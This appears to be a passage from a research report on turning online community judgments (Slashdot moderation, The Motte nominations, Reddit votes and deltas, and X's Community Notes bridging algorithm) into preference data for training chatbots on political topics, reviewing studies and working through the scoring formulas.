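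The experts marked fewer than 30% of the comments as needing intervention, while some crowd raters marked up to 90%. The two groups also seemed to judge comments by different criteria. Misinformation, disrespect and inappropriateness best predicted the crowd raters' decisions, while constructiveness, meaning whether the comment helped the discussion, best predicted the experts'. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups had different instructions and the experts saw a chart of the features that had led a model to select each comment.

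Hiring experts doesn't solve the problem, because they barely agreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.055, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Across batches of crowd raters, it ranged from −0.095 to 0.221. However, the experts came from different institutions and had no common rulebook. The moderators of a single forum have shared rules, past cases and colleagues who can overrule them. If their labels are more consistent than the experts' labels, that is probably due more to how the forum is organized than to the individual moderators.

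### Slashdot's moderators and their reviewers

Slashdot, a technology news site, had its readers moderate comments. Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, analysed two months of its logs from summer 2003, covering 489,948 comments and 293,608 moderations.

Each comment had a score between −1 and +5, and most started at +1. The site gave members in good standing five points to use within three days. Each point raised or lowered a comment's score by one, and the member had to choose a description for it, such as "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic" or "Troll". These descriptions make the record more informative than a count of upvotes, because a developer could use the points for insight and ignore the points for jokes.

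Other members, called meta-moderators, then reviewed the moderations. They saw the comment and the description, could open the surrounding thread, and marked the decision as fair or unfair. They made 1.58 million of these judgments, more than five for each moderation. They agreed with 94% of the positive moderations and 77% of the negative ones. If that pattern holds elsewhere, nominations should be more reliable labels than removals.

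Comparing the meta-moderators' agreement with the experts' low kappa makes that agreement look stronger than it is. Meta-moderators saw each decision before judging it, and it is easier to accept someone else's decision as fair than to reach the same one independently. Raw percentages are also higher than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Still, only about 2% of moderators had most of their reviews go against them, so very few were applying a wholly different standard.

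The comments that moderators overlooked are a bigger problem for training data. Members moderated 59% of the comments in the first fifth of a discussion but only 7% of those in the last fifth. A typical discussion was half over in less than three hours, but more than 40% of the comments that reached +4 took longer than that to do so. Replies fared worse than comments that opened a new thread. The gap between early and late comments remained after Lampe and Resnick accounted for length, anonymity and the writer's reputation on the site, which suggests that late comments weren't overlooked simply because they were worse.

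Mistakes also tended to last. When at least two-thirds of reviewers considered a negative moderation unfair, another moderator reversed it only 40% of the time. If the comment's score had fallen to −1, moderators reversed the unfair moderation 25% of the time, probably because many readers had chosen to hide such comments.

The absence of moderation on Slashdot doesn't necessarily mean that a comment is average. Moderators left 72% of comments unrated, some because their score was already right and others because nobody with moderation points had seen them. A preference pair that ranks a praised early comment above an unrated late one may therefore teach a model to value whatever early comments have in common. Comparing only moderated comments posted within a few minutes of each other would remove much of this distortion.

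### Nominations on The Motte

Reddit's moderators have many ways to punish users but few ways to praise them. *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) describes how moderators work around this by pinning a good post, labeling it, linking to it in the sidebar or writing an encouraging reply. Little of this is usable as data. For example, the pins recorded in a moderation log don't reliably identify good posts, because moderators also pin announcements.

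The Motte is a forum for political and cultural argument. According to its founding statement, it exists so that people with sharply different views can examine their own beliefs and each other's. Members can nominate a good comment through the same menu they use to report a bad one, by choosing "Actually A Quality Contribution!" Moderators review the nominations and publish their selections in a regular post, the *Quality Contributions Roundup*, which newcomers can use as a guide to how they are expected to take part.

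*So You Want to Win an AAQC This Year*, a member's guide to earning the award, describes how moderators select posts. One nomination can be enough. One moderator leads the selection, and the others can in effect veto a post. According to the guide, the lead moderator treats the award as a reward for contributing to the community rather than a mark of accuracy, and moderators will select posts they disagree with.

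If that is right, the nominations are close to the label a developer needs, one that people award across political lines. But the evidence is thin. The guide's author calls it "unscientific", and it doesn't include a count of how often people nominate an opponent's comment. A developer could check by estimating the politics of nominators and authors from their other comments, but would need the forum's private records to know who nominated each comment.

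The guide is more convincing about what winning posts have in common, because anyone can read them in the roundups. They tend to be long, and specialist knowledge or a fresh angle on a familiar subject helps. Insults usually rule a post out, although one furious attack on another member won an award and became famous on the forum. According to the guide, a few enthusiasts probably make most of the nominations, on the subjects they care about, in weekly threads with more than a thousand posts.

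Some of these qualities would transfer badly to a chatbot. Length is one, since reward models already overvalue it. Novelty matters to people who have read a hundred posts about immigration, but the standard arguments may be more useful to someone asking a chatbot about it for the first time. The guide also warns that signs of AI writing put off both nominators and moderators. Developers would be training a chatbot on posts that members valued partly because a person made the effort to write them.

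The roundups contain only the nominations that moderators selected. The most useful comparison would be with the nominations they rejected, because at least one member thought well of each nomination, but the rejected ones stay in the moderators' report folders. With public data alone, a developer would have to compare a selected reply with another reply to the same comment, without knowing whether any nominator had read the other reply.

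The two-stage process also combines members' values with moderators' values. *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale* (Weld, 2025) found in surveys of Reddit communities that members most often put the quality of content first. Moderators gave more weight than other members to safety, diversity and engagement, and less to democracy. A nomination that passes both stages has satisfied an interested reader and someone responsible for the whole forum. This combination may suit a chatbot that talks to the public, but it doesn't represent what members alone would choose.

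### Volunteer reviewers on The Motte

The Motte also has a banner inviting ordinary members to spend a few minutes reviewing comments, and their judgments go to the moderators as suggestions. Zorba, the forum's administrator, told members in a post that a volunteer's influence depends, more or less, on how closely their votes match the moderators' decisions. A commenter under one *Quality Contributions Roundup* said more bluntly that the system throws mismatched votes "in the bin". At the time, Zorba planned to let the system eventually make some decisions automatically.

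Zorba keeps each volunteer's score hidden so that nobody can build up influence through accurate voting and then use it on a comment attacking a group they hate. Some of the most reliable volunteers never comment. Their votes add the judgment of people who read the arguments without taking part in them, which is an advantage over nominations and Slashdot's points.

Under this design, volunteers who disagree with the moderators for good reasons lose influence just as inattentive ones do, so the weighted result is best understood as an estimate of what the moderators would have decided. That makes it a kind of reward model built from people, which a developer could use to get many more labels at the moderators' standard. The result doesn't show whether members share that standard, and the forum doesn't publish the votes that would.

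### Deltas and strict answers

On r/ChangeMyView, a member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Anyone whose view a reply has changed, even slightly, can award that reply a delta and must explain what changed. A delta is hard to confuse with prior agreement, because the person who gives it started out disagreeing. Deltas also produce unusually clean preference pairs, in which two replies respond to the same opening post but only one earned a delta. A missing delta is still ambiguous, since the poster may have stopped reading or may already have conceded the point to someone who replied sooner.

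Users of r/ChangeMyView award deltas to comments that change their minds, and a false statistic can do that as well as a true one. They have also asked for opposition, which a chatbot user who asks how rent control works has not. A model trained to earn deltas would learn to change people's opinions, which OpenAI's rule against steering users is meant to prevent. Deltas would be safer as training data for requests where users explicitly ask for the strongest case against their own view.

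r/AskHistorians, where members put questions about history to anyone with the knowledge to answer, sets a much higher floor than most subreddits. Its rules demand in-depth answers that reflect current scholarship, and contributors must provide sources on request. Moderators remove short, speculative or joking replies, sometimes until a popular question has no visible answers. An answer that stays up has therefore met a standard of effort and evidence, and a removed answer to the same question could serve as the loser in a pair. The community also gives out awards for the best answers, and Lambert and colleagues mention its weekly thread for posts that people overlooked, a partial remedy for the problem Lampe and Resnick found on Slashdot.

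The drawback of r/AskHistorians is that it doesn't allow questions about the last 20 years, so it has nothing on current politicians or bills. It could still teach a model to use proper evidence when explaining the origins of a dispute over immigration or policing. Its standard would be harder to apply to questions that depend mainly on values, because scholarship can't settle them.

### What each label measures

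The ratings below are rough estimates, based on who gives each label and what the community asks them to judge. A strong rating in the last column is a drawback, because the label then partly records whether the judge shared the writer's opinion.

| Label | Tone | Effort | Evidence | Persuasion | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit removal with no reason | Some | Little | Little | None | Some; varies by subreddit |
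| Reddit removal under a civility rule | Strong | None | None | None | Some |
| Slashdot points for "Insightful" | Little | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| The Motte nomination, selected by moderators | Some | Strong | Some | Little | Little, if the member's guide is right |
| The Motte volunteer review | Strong | Some | Little | None | Some; follows the moderators |
| r/ChangeMyView delta | Some | Some | Some | Strong | Little at the start of the exchange |
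| r/AskHistorians answer that stays up | Some | Strong | Strong | None | Little |

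## Models trained on community approval

Most researchers who train models on community judgments use votes, because votes are plentiful and published nominations are scarce. The trained models predict with better-than-chance accuracy what a subreddit will upvote, and they get better at writing replies in its style. But researchers usually test whether a reply would please the community that supplied the data. In the main experiments, they did not compare these models with one trained on crowd ratings, or ask people on both sides of an issue whether the answers were fair.

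### Preference pairs from votes

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2022, set the pattern for later work. Each example uses a Reddit post as the prompt and two comments on it as the responses. The comment with more upvotes counts as the preferred response only if it was also posted later.

Suppose a comment posted at 9:00 has 40 upvotes and one posted at 11:00 has 90. The dataset includes this pair because the later comment got more votes in less time. If the 9:00 comment had the 90 upvotes, the dataset would leave the pair out, because the lead might come entirely from the head start. This rule partly addresses the problem Lampe and Resnick found on Slashdot. A good late comment that nobody saw never counts as worse than an earlier one, though it can still count as worse than one posted even later. The rule also corrects only for time,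 so a comment that takes an early lead may still sit higher on the page and gather more votes because of it.

A bigger problem for political data is that people upvote what they agree with. The Stanford dataset draws mainly on subreddits where people go for knowledge. On a cooking forum, agreeing with an answer is nearly the same as thinking it is good, but votes can reflect bias even on expert forums. *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards* (Efstratiou, 2024) cites interviews in which moderators of r/AskHistorians said that visitors mostly upvote attractive answers that fit their biases, and that more accurate answers get fewer votes. Votes on that subreddit therefore label answers differently from its moderators' removals, and probably less well.

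Votes may not reflect what voters think. In a survey reported in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), participants said they were likely to upvote 83.0% of viewpoints that fitted a subreddit's prevailing opinion and 65.4% of viewpoints that didn't. The gap remained even when participants agreed with the viewpoint. If people vote as they say they do, the scores make a community look more united than it is, and training on them amplifies the majority further.

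Some evidence points the other way. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) examined about 800 Reddit posts on data centres and found no significant difference in the share of upvotes between supportive, opposing and neutral posts. But people can choose where to post, and an opponent of data centres may well pick a subreddit full of other opponents.

### Naming the community in the prompt

The same comment on immigration might do well in r/AskALiberal and badly in r/Conservative, and pooling the two communities' votes hides the difference. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the subreddit's name before the prompt during both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so that the model can learn a different preference for each community.

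The dataset has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits. It uses the Stanford posting-time rule and also requires the winner to have at least twice the loser's upvotes. The 63 political subreddits supply 242,485 pairs, far more political material than the roughly 6,700 left- and right-leaning documents in OLMo 2's preference data.

Kumar and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, and asked GPT-4 which of two answers would get more upvotes in a given subreddit. On political questions, the model given the subreddit's name beat one trained with ordinary DPO 59.7% of the time. When they instead gave it the name of a random subreddit from the same subject area, its political answers won only 41.2% of comparisons with those written for the right subreddit. This was the lowest figure of the five subject areas, and finance had the highest at 47.8%.

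Human raters confirmed part of this result. Kumar and colleagues found it too hard to recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they hired crowd workers who resembled them, such as conservatives for r/Conservative, and asked them to guess which answer the subreddit would upvote. For r/Conservative, the workers chose the ComPO answer 50.6% of the time and the DPO answer 27.6%; the rest were ties. That comparison used only 29 questions, and agreement among the workers across all eight subreddits tested was modest (Fleiss' kappa of 0.36).

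One example shows that the ComPO model had learned to fit its answers to the audience. A member of r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The DPO model recommended CNN, the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and several others, while the ComPO model recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. The human judges unanimously preferred the ComPO model's answer, although neither model gave any evidence that its sources were accurate.

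In a chatbot that serves the public, tailoring answers to the politics of a user's community is a form of political sycophancy. OpenAI's rule that objectivity should change only on explicit instruction would forbid it, and Kumar and colleagues themselves warn about echo chambers. A more promising use of the technique would be to score each candidate answer under the names of several opposing subreddits and reward the answers that do well under all of them. ComPO did not test this.

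### Learning from replies that a community accepts

Many communities have too few votes to supply preference pairs. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, tried to do without preference labels altogether. Their assumption is that the replies a community accepts in similar situations resemble one another, so a new reply that falls among them is probably one the community would like. The method has five steps:

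1. An encoder turns each past conversation and each accepted reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
2. For a new prompt, the method finds the 150 past conversations nearest to it and collects the replies they received.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how densely those past replies surround it.
4. The candidate in the denser region becomes the winner of a preference pair, and the other becomes the loser.
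5. Ordinary DPO trains the language model on these pairs.

The score in the third step is a kernel density estimate. If $x$ is the embedding of a candidate and $x_1, \dots, x_{150}$ are the embeddings of the past replies, then

$$\text{score}(x) = \log \frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Each past reply's contribution shrinks to almost nothing as its distance from the candidate grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it shrinks.

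To check the idea, Gerard and Volkova used the score to guess which of two comments in the Stanford dataset had won the vote. The table gives the share of correct guesses in five of the seven subreddits. Random guessing would score 0.50. The middle column uses a fixed random sample of replies instead of replies to similar posts, and the last column gives results for a reward model trained on the votes.

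| Subreddit | Density, similar posts | Density, random sample | Reward model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| r/askhr | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| r/asksocialscience | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| r/changemyview | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| r/askculinary | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The r/askhistorians result is impressive for a method that uses no vote data, although the test had only 164 pairs and the two-point gap is within the margin of error. The method did worse on r/changemyview, the only debating forum, and was 16 points behind on r/asksocialscience.

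"Accepted" is a weak standard in this test because the pool of past replies included those that lost the votes as well as those that won. The score therefore measures how typical a reply is. A typical answer on r/AskHistorians is a good one because moderators have already removed the weak answers. On a political forum, the typical reply to a post about gun control is whatever the majority there usually says on the subject, so the method would mark down an original argument, the kind of comment that tends to win nominations on The Motte.

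Gerard and Volkova then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small model, for four communities that had no preference labels. Three were support communities for people with eating disorders, and the fourth consisted of Russian-language groups documenting a conflict on the social network VKontakte. Three language models judged the results. The new method modestly outperformed supervised fine-tuning on text from the same community, winning 53.8% of comparisons for the Reddit community, 57.6% for the forums, 56.9% for Twitter and 55.3% for VKontakte. (The Reddit figure is from the paper's results table, but its text gives 58.8%.) Most of the improvement over the original model, which lost between 72% and 81% of its comparisons, seems to come simply from training on the community's text.

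The judges looked for relevance and authenticity, meaning that a reply sounded like the community. Sounding like the community is a reasonable goal for a support group, where a generic reply can hurt, but a bad one for politics. In the paper's example from VKontakte, a member responds to news about sanctions by demanding to know who is responsible "for this madness". The unadapted model says the subject is complex, which counts as a failure by the standard of authenticity.

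The method can also produce meaningless pairs. In one conversation about whether pharmacies can safely make their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, both candidates were poor, and the one that explained the keto diet scored higher. Gerard and Volkova recommend explicit human supervision for communities that are small, polarised or changing fast, or whose norms are harmful, and most political forums fit that description.

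### How well models recognise what a community values

A reward model trained on votes is useful only if it can identify from the text what a community values. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits about games, science, general questions, advice and politics. Half the comments scored in the top 5% for their subreddit, and half scored below the 70th percentile. Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier than ranking all comments.

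The results below are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Prefer the less toxic comment | 0.45 |
| DialogRPT, an older model trained on scores from across Reddit | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, given the subreddit's description and the parent comment | 0.62 |
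| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned, with the same context | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately on each subreddit | 0.74 |

GPT-4o was the best of the prompted models, but a four-billion-parameter model beat it after a little training. With the simplest prompts, the large models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. Goyal and colleagues read through GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often misclassified short, funny or profane comments as poor.

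Some of those mistakes in predicting votes are desirable when the reward model is used to train a chatbot. A one-line joke about a senator can be the most upvoted comment in a thread and still be a bad answer to someone who wants to understand a bill. A reward model that scored 0.74 would predict votes better but might be worse for training a model to discuss politics.

The 0.45 for toxicity means that the more toxic of two comments was slightly more likely to be the high-scoring one. But Goyal and colleagues left out removed comments, which presumably include the most abusive ones. The result therefore shows that avoiding toxicity doesn't help predict votes among comments that moderators let stand, but it isn't evidence that communities like abuse.

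There are other reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, which includes Donald Trump's first election. Unlike the Stanford dataset, VASTU doesn't match comments by post or posting time, so a model can improve its score by learning which topics were popular. The prompted models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, are now old, and a current model might narrow the gap without further training.

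Prompted models also did poorly on a second benchmark, which used newer comments. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) has 12,149 questions built from 6,919 subreddits, with comments from as late as September 2025. Given a profile of a subreddit and about four comments, a model had to pick the comment that members liked best. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Accuracy was lower for subreddits with fewer subscribers.

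Lin and Wei also tested whether models use votes to identify a community. The models had to name a subreddit from a question, some replies and the spread of votes. DeepSeek-V3 kept 94% of its accuracy when the votes were hidden, because it recognised the subreddit from its subject and vocabulary. A developer who wants a model to apply the standards of a small forum such as The Motte therefore can't expect a prompt describing the forum to be enough, at least with models of that generation. The developer would need the forum's own data.

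A good predictor can become less accurate on newer comments. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict which of two comments had the higher score in 45 subreddits, and it was right 84.9% of the time. Its training data came from 2022, and its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from January 2023. VASTU can't measure this kind of decline because its training and test comments come from the same nine months.

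### Shared norms or shared politics

The political subreddits were the most predictable group in VASTU. ModernBERT scored 0.76 on them and 0.72 on games and science. Goyal and colleagues suggest that political communities may value a consistent kind of writing, such as civil and well-reasoned argument, which would be encouraging for anyone hoping to train a chatbot on their votes. A less encouraging explanation is that members upvote their own side, and a model can easily classify comments by side.

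The paper's analysis of a simpler model gives the first explanation little support. In the political subreddits, polite, supportive and agreeable language slightly lowered predicted approval, as did words associated with reasoning, such as those for cause and certainty. Readable writing raised it. The effects are small and counting words is a crude way to detect reasoning, but if approved comments were more civil and better argued, polite language and reasoning words should have raised predicted approval.

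It's also doubtful that community approval is unusually predictable in politics. VASTU has only three political subreddits: r/CanadaPolitics, r/PoliticalDiscussion and r/socialism. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy for r/Conservative was 75.4%, well below the average. When Kumar and colleagues trained reward models that knew the subreddit, politics had the lowest accuracy of their five areas, at 64.2%.

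The underlying problem is easier to see in a simple formula. Let $q$ be how well a comment argues and $s$ be how far it takes the community's side. Its expected score is then roughly

$$v = a\,q + b\,s.$$

A developer wants votes from a community where $a$ is large and $b$ is small. But a model can predict $v$ well if either is large, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a community with high standards from a partisan one.

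An experiment could test whether a community's votes reflect its norms of argument or its politics. Researchers would take a contested issue and write four versions of a comment, with one good argument and one bad argument for each side. People from each side would check that their own case was put fairly. Researchers would then show the versions at random to consenting members of a left-wing and a right-wing community, with scores hidden, and collect real votes. If the good arguments won in both communities regardless of side, the communities would share norms of argument. If the winner changed with the community, the votes would mostly reflect politics.

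A version that takes less work uses existing data, training a model on one camp's votes and testing it on the other camp's, with threads about the same issues. An AUROC well above 0.5 would point to shared norms, while one below 0.5 would mean that each side tends to upvote what the other rejects.

*ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the full experiment. It used a language model to rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of formality, sarcasm and other qualities while keeping the content the same. A second model, trained on each subreddit's votes, predicted how the community would receive each version. In the political subreddits, predicted approval hardly changed between formal and neutral wording but dropped steeply as the wording became casual. The predicted reactions to humour and supportiveness in r/republican and r/democrats also rose and fell together around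 the 2020 election. Both findings suggest that opposing communities share some norms of style. However, no real members voted on the rewrites, and the prediction model picked the higher-scoring of two real comments only 73.9% of the time. The rewrites also kept each comment's political position, so *ValueScope* measured part of $a$ and none of $b$.

*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) uses real votes, which ValueScope lacks. It compared types of argument on r/changemyview and on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning, controlling for the topic but not for the side a comment took. Largely the same types earned more upvotes on each topic, which is what shared norms would produce. Unfortunately, personal stories did especially well on every topic, and a chatbot has none of its own. Both forums also attract people who enjoy arguments.

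Results from more partisan communities are less hopeful. Efstratiou studied members of r/The_Donald, r/Conservative, r/SandersForPresident and the far-left r/ChapoTrapHouse who also took part in r/changemyview. They wrote less hostile comments than similar members of their home subreddits, yet their average scores there were between 2.5% and 19.2% lower. The gaps are small relative to the spread of scores, and most tests in r/Conservative showed no clear difference. The r/changemyview participants also linked to less one-sided news sources, so other members may have scored them lower for their moderate opinions, their milder tone or both.

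In ComPO, telling the reward model which political subreddit it was judging raised its accuracy only from 63.4% to 64.2%. Most of what it could learn about votes was apparently common to all 63 subreddits, suggesting shared norms. But two replies to the same post may often take the same political side, and then their side can't explain why voters preferred one of them.

Hebert, Kopp and Cohen (2026), in *Community Norms in the Spotlight*, propose teaching models the norms of communities from unlabelled discussions before training them for any particular task. In their one preliminary experiment, a model learned to place discussions from the same group of subreddits close together. The political groups, left-leaning and right-leaning, were defined by which subreddits had members in common. The model separated them clearly. The paper calls this a separation of norms, but the model could have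 separated the groups by learning their political opinions.

Before the full experiment is done, a developer can, as a precaution, sort comments by the side they take and keep only pairs in which both comments take the same side, drawing equally on left-wing and right-wing communities. Those pairs can't directly teach the model which side to favour, but they can still teach it to argue the way partisans like, which may include contempt for opponents.

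Estimating $b$ and subtracting its effect would be a more direct remedy, but it requires knowing how each person votes across many comments. Reddit publishes only vote totals, whereas Community Notes publishes individual ratings, which its algorithm uses to separate a note's appeal to one side from its appeal to both.

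## How Community Notes scores agreement across camps

X shows a contributor's note on a potentially misleading post only if people who usually disagree rate the note helpful. X publishes the scoring code and the ratings, so a developer can recompute the scores. Meta and TikTok have adopted similar systems, but neither company gives outsiders access to its data or algorithm (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*).

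### From a proposed note to a published one

A note goes through five steps, most of which Laprevotte describes in *Needs More Ratings* (2026):

1. A contributor writes a note of up to 280 characters, often with a link to a source. Since July 2025, AI agents run by outside developers can submit notes too.
2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. They mostly choose which notes to rate, though X also shows them some at random.
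3. Every hour, X refits its scoring model to the ratings and labels each note "currently rated helpful", "currently rated not helpful" or "needs more ratings".
4. A note that newly qualifies as helpful waits 30 to 60 minutes while more ratings arrive. If it still qualifies, it appears under the post.
5. The label can change until two weeks after the note's creation, when X locks it.

Early labels are unreliable as training data, so a developer should use the locked labels. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 43,782 notes that had appeared on posts and found that 30.2% later disappeared.

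### Why X stopped counting votes

When Twitter (now X) began testing the system in January 2021, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall in *The Making of Community Notes* that the team soon looked for something better, because people could easily game a vote count when the code and data were public. The team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, before settling on bridging.

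Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations, lets participants write comments and vote on one another's. It groups people who vote alike, and its measure of "group-informed consensus" favours comments that win agreement across the groups. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the Community Notes algorithm, cites Polis as a forerunner. It also cites a leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts attracted likes from both Democrats and Republicans. The paper's own method places people along a continuous scale rather than in groups, because a scale suits a population with many people near the middle.

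Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) give the general theory in *Bridging Systems*. They define bridging as increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides, and stress that this doesn't require everyone to believe the same things. They focus mainly on social media feeds, which usually rank posts by how many clicks, likes and replies they are likely to get. The Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking* likewise proposes that platforms reward content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences. Community Notes applies the idea to the much narrower task of choosing short corrections.

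Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with the 84% rule in a survey of Twitter users. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. Notes that passed the 84% rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the tweet, while notes the bridging algorithm chose made them 41% less likely. Respondents also found the bridging notes more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

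The 41% reduction is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the same survey the team used to choose the best of several algorithms, and the top result in such a comparison is usually partly due to luck. In a later survey, with new notes and a lower threshold for including them, the reduction was about 26%.

### The scoring model

The algorithm predicts the rating that rater $u$ will give note $n$ as

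$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n.$$

- $\mu$ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful. Truong and colleagues report a value of 0.17 for the full dataset.
- $i_u$ is the rater's leniency. Someone who calls almost everything helpful has a high $i_u$.
- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.
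- $i_n$ is the note intercept, or bridging score. It is the part of the note's approval that the other terms don't explain.

The method is called matrix factorization, and streaming services have used it to predict which films a customer will like. A streaming service needs the whole prediction because it tailors recommendations to each customer. Community Notes keeps only $i_n$, which is the same for everyone, as the note's score.

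The algorithm infers viewpoint factors from the ratings, without being given labels for who is on the left or the right. If two groups of raters repeatedly disagree about the same notes, giving the groups factors with opposite signs makes their ratings easier to predict. In production each rater has only one viewpoint factor, so the model can miss a second axis of disagreement.

Fitting the model means choosing all these numbers to minimise

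$$\sum_{(u,n)} (r_{un} - \hat r_{un})^2 + 0.15\,(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + 0.03\,(f_u^2 + f_n^2),$$

where the sum covers every rating that someone actually gave. The squared differences measure how wrong the predictions are. The other terms are penalties that pull each number towards zero unless the ratings give a good reason for it to be larger. With roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, the model has about 9 million numbers to fit, and many of them rest on only a few ratings.

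The penalty on the intercepts is five times the penalty on the factors, so when approval could reflect either a good note or a sympathetic audience, the fit attributes more of it to the audience. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they considered publishing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

### One hundred raters and two notes

The effect is easiest to see without the penalties. Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1, and set $\mu$ and every $i_u$ to zero. All 80 raters with a factor of +1 rate note A helpful, and none of the other 20 do. On each side, 70% of raters rate note B helpful.

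For note A, the prediction should be 1 on the larger side and 0 on the smaller:

$$i_n + f_n = 1, \qquad i_n - f_n = 0,$$

so $i_n$ and $f_n$ are both 0.5. For note B, both predictions should be 0.7, so $i_n$ is 0.7 and $f_n$ is 0.

| | Helpful, larger side | Helpful, smaller side | Average rating | Bridging score | Viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
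| Note B | 70% | 70% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Averaging ranks A first, while bridging ranks B first. In this simple case, the bridging score is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, so the side with 20 raters counts as much as the side with 80.

But the bridging score alone doesn't guarantee agreement. Note A scores 0.5 even though one side rejects it completely, and a note that half of each side finds helpful would also score 0.5. Only the viewpoint factor distinguishes them, so a developer who trains a model on bridging scores should keep the factors too.

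### What a note must pass

To be published, a note needs a bridging score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint factor strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. In the example, note A has a high enough score but fails because its factor is exactly 0.5. A note also needs at least five ratings and a minimum surplus of "helpful" ratings over "not helpful" ones. In the original version, notes scoring −0.08 or lower were labeled "not helpful", and notes between the two score thresholds needed more ratings.

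The original algorithm fits the model twice and leaves some raters out of the second fit. After the first fit, it gives the notes provisional labels and drops anyone whose early ratings matched those labels less than about two-thirds of the time. Together with a similar check on people who write notes, this removed roughly half of the raters and ratings in the data that Wojcik and colleagues used. As in The Motte's volunteer review, someone who dissents for good reasons loses influence.

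X has since added other scoring models, including the Gaussian scorer in late 2025, which can publish notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and found that only 59.2% of the notes X published in a recent period met both of the model's main requirements. Imperfections in the rebuilt model explain some of the mismatch, but "published by X" and "has a core bridging score of at least 0.40" are still different labels, and a developer has to choose between them.

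### Why a good note may need 36 ratings

The penalty on $i_n$ makes the score depend on how many people rated the note. X's code averages the prediction errors over ratings and the penalties over notes. As a result, Laprevotte calculates, each note in effect starts with 8.97 imaginary ratings that show no sign of helpfulness. If $k$ people have rated a note, its score is

$$i_n = \bar r \cdot \frac{k}{k + 8.97}.$$

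Here $\bar r$ is the average after subtracting the rater's leniency, the viewpoint term and $\mu$ from each rating. It isn't the share of raters who chose "helpful". Statisticians use the term "shrinkage" for this pull towards zero.

Take a note with $\bar r = 0.5$, comfortably above the threshold. After 20 ratings its score is $0.5 \times 20/28.97$, or 0.35, so it waits. It reaches 0.40 at 36 ratings, even if the new raters think no better of it than the earlier ones did. The formula gives these minimums for other values of $\bar r$:

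| Average remainder $\bar r$ | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or less | Never reaches it |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 9 |

If $\mu$ is 0.17 and the raters are of average leniency ($i_u = 0$) and evenly balanced in viewpoint, even a note that everybody calls helpful has an $\bar r$ of 0.83 and still needs nine ratings. The delay exists because five early raters may be friends of the author or simply unrepresentative.

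The penalties also make the algorithm stricter about one-sided support. Penalties of this size lower note A's bridging score from 0.50 to about 0.45 and raise its viewpoint factor to about 0.52, because the fit now attributes more of the note's support to raters who share its viewpoint and less to the note itself.

Shrinkage can also make a "helpful" rating lower a note's score, which matters near the threshold. Suppose the note with 36 ratings gets one more "helpful", from a lenient rater who shares its viewpoint. If the model already predicted 0.7 for that rater before considering the note's own merit, only 0.3 is left for merit to explain. That is below the note's current score, so the score falls to 0.398 and the note no longer qualifies. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, found that in some cases a "not helpful" rating also raises the score. For training, the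 continuous score is safer than a yes-or-no label, because a single rating can flip the label. Researchers already use the continuous score. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, for example, uses it to measure the helpfulness of notes written by people or AI.

### Most notes never get a verdict

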